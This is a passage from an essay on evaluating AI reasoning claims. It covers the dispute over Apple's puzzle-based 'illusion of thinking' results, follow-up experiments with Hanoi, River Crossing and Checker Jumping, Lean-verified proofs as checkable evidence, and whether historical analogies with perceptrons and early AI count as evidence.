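Lawsen also blamed the Hanoi results on the length of the answers. Moving n disks means moving n − 1 of them out of the way, moving the largest, and moving the n − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move:

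| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could list the moves for 13 disks in 64,000 tokens. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though the number of trials was small.

This argument explains the failures with 13 or more disks, but the models were already failing at about eight. An early version of Lawsen's comment explained those failures by assuming that a model had to write out the whole list again after every move, which would have used up the tokens at about seven disks. Lawsen dropped the assumption when readers pointed out that models don't do this, and argued instead that they stop early to keep their answers short.

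In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also had a good answer to the objection about length. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, but a model that runs out of space or stops listing moves early would leave the list unfinished rather than make an illegal move.

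Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer could be too long, and the model still failed at around eight disks. When they gave it only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. Those large puzzles were easier than their size suggests because the boat held four, so one pair could ferry the other 99 across, a pair at a time, in 197 crossings. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, though Apple's researchers had used it as theirs.

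A flaw in the test caused the River Crossing failures with six or more pairs, but the models did fail at Hanoi with eight disks. Later work suggests that the Hanoi failures didn't reveal a fundamental barrier.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) told newer models the winning method and asked for each move in a separate, fresh conversation. (Both list Apple among their affiliations.) In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given move wrong at most 8% of the time. If those errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 attempts at each move would be wrong less than once in 10,000 moves.

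Checker Jumping was harder because the errors clustered on a few moves that a model got wrong more than half the time. Voting makes such errors more likely. If 60% of attempts make the same mistake, a majority of 11 makes it about 75% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model look eight moves ahead when its attempts disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 then solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models in the Apple study had failed at four of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Different models also made errors on different moves, which is evidence against the puzzle having exposed a limit they all shared.

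Part of Apple's finding still holds in newer models. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models a task built on parity. A hidden formula outputs 1 when an odd number of its terms are true. The model is given the first terms and some examples, and has to find the next term. For each example, it must work out whether an odd or even number of the known terms are true, and cancel their effect. As the number of known terms grew, the accuracy of both small and leading models collapsed, except when they could write and run code.

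Apple's researchers had deliberately ruled out such tools. They compared the models to students in a mathematics exam, where the teacher knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. That is a reasonable test, but its result is about unaided models. A company deciding whether to use an AI system to plan deliveries will normally let it run code, so the experiments with code are the relevant ones for that decision.

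### Can anyone check the claim directly?

When most AI researchers dismissed probability despite de Dombal's success with it, they gave more weight to the method's reputation than to his result. People can make the same mistake today if they dismiss a new result because AI companies have exaggerated before.

The more directly others can check a company's claim, the less the company's record should matter. At one extreme is a mathematical proof written in Lean, such as the Lean version of Anthropic's proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel runs the same check whether a famous mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

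Suppose you expect only one in a thousand of a company's mathematical announcements to be true, and that the proof checker Lean would accept a false proof once in a million times. If Lean accepts the company's proof, the odds that the theorem is true are about 1,000 to 1. Someone who trusted the company from the start would be even more confident, but the difference is too small to matter in practice, and the history of claims like those in the 1958 newspaper coverage of the perceptron no longer helps in judging the theorem.

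A reader still has to check that the formal theorem matches the announced result. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero (2 − 3 equals 0), so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it appears to. Checking the definitions takes expertise, but it doesn't require trusting whoever wrote the proof.

Lean also checks only the theorem. Claims about the model, such as how many other problems it tried and failed to solve or whether it could run a research project, need other evidence.

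Many results are neither proofs nor mere promises. A simulator can instantly check a list of Tower of Hanoi moves. Hidden tests can check a program, but only as well as the quality of the tests allows, and SWE-bench Verified shows how much can go wrong with them.

At the other extreme, some people claim that AI will soon do most office work, or that a system has general intelligence. Nobody can check these claims directly, so people infer them from results on narrower tasks. Early researchers made a mistaken inference of this kind about chess.

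Today's evidence is much broader than a chess match, but it is uneven. In February, Bengio and colleagues called the performance of leading systems "jagged". The systems had reached gold-medal level on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Some of these weaknesses may already be gone, but the unevenness still makes it risky to assume that a system can do one kind of work because it can do another that seems harder.

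Past forecasts matter more here because the evidence is weaker. A weak result leaves people close to their starting estimates, which draw on base rates and the record of earlier promises.

It often helps to ask for a smaller claim that somebody could check now. If a company says that its system can do the work of an insurance office, the company should be able to say how many of last month's insurance claims the system settled, how many of those a person had to correct, and who chose which ones it received. The answers wouldn't prove anything about offices in general, but they would reduce how much has to be inferred.

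### When is a historical comparison only a story?

In 2025, a sceptic could have answered the makers of reasoning models by quoting the 1958 predictions about the perceptron, and an enthusiast could have answered Apple's paper by quoting Minsky and Papert's hunch about many-layered networks. Both comparisons were available before anyone ran an experiment. Somebody still had to examine the paper's river-crossing puzzle to discover that six pairs can't cross in a boat for three. Cases like this support the objection that history mostly gives each side a ready-made story for what it already believes.

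*The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog's survey of more than 40 works on the history of machine learning, gives a reason to take the objection seriously. The popular works, usually written by people in the field, tend to give too much space to events close to the author and to promote a particular view of the subject. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog warn that false claims can spread this way. The story that a single book killed neural networks did. They still think researchers should study history, partly because it shows that the dominant approach of any period had alternatives.

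The objection is right when someone cites a past case without saying what it has in common with the present one. A simple test is to substitute a case that ended differently. If "they said that about perceptrons too" sounds no more convincing than "they said that about deep learning too", neither remark is evidence.

At the end of his article, McDermott wrote that people in other fields would prove "to suffer from equally bad faults". If he was right, a long list of embarrassing episodes in AI doesn't show that claims about AI deserve more suspicion than claims about new drugs or batteries. To show that they do, someone would also have to count the failures in those fields.

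But the objection fails when a past mistake suggests something a reader can check. For example, the confusion over the 1969 theorems is a reason to ask which machine a sceptical researcher tested. An enthusiast might suspect that papers with negative conclusions rely on older and weaker models. Gringras and Salahshoor checked this and found no evidence for it. The models in the negative papers were, if anything, 0.29 points closer to the best available than the models in the positive ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.
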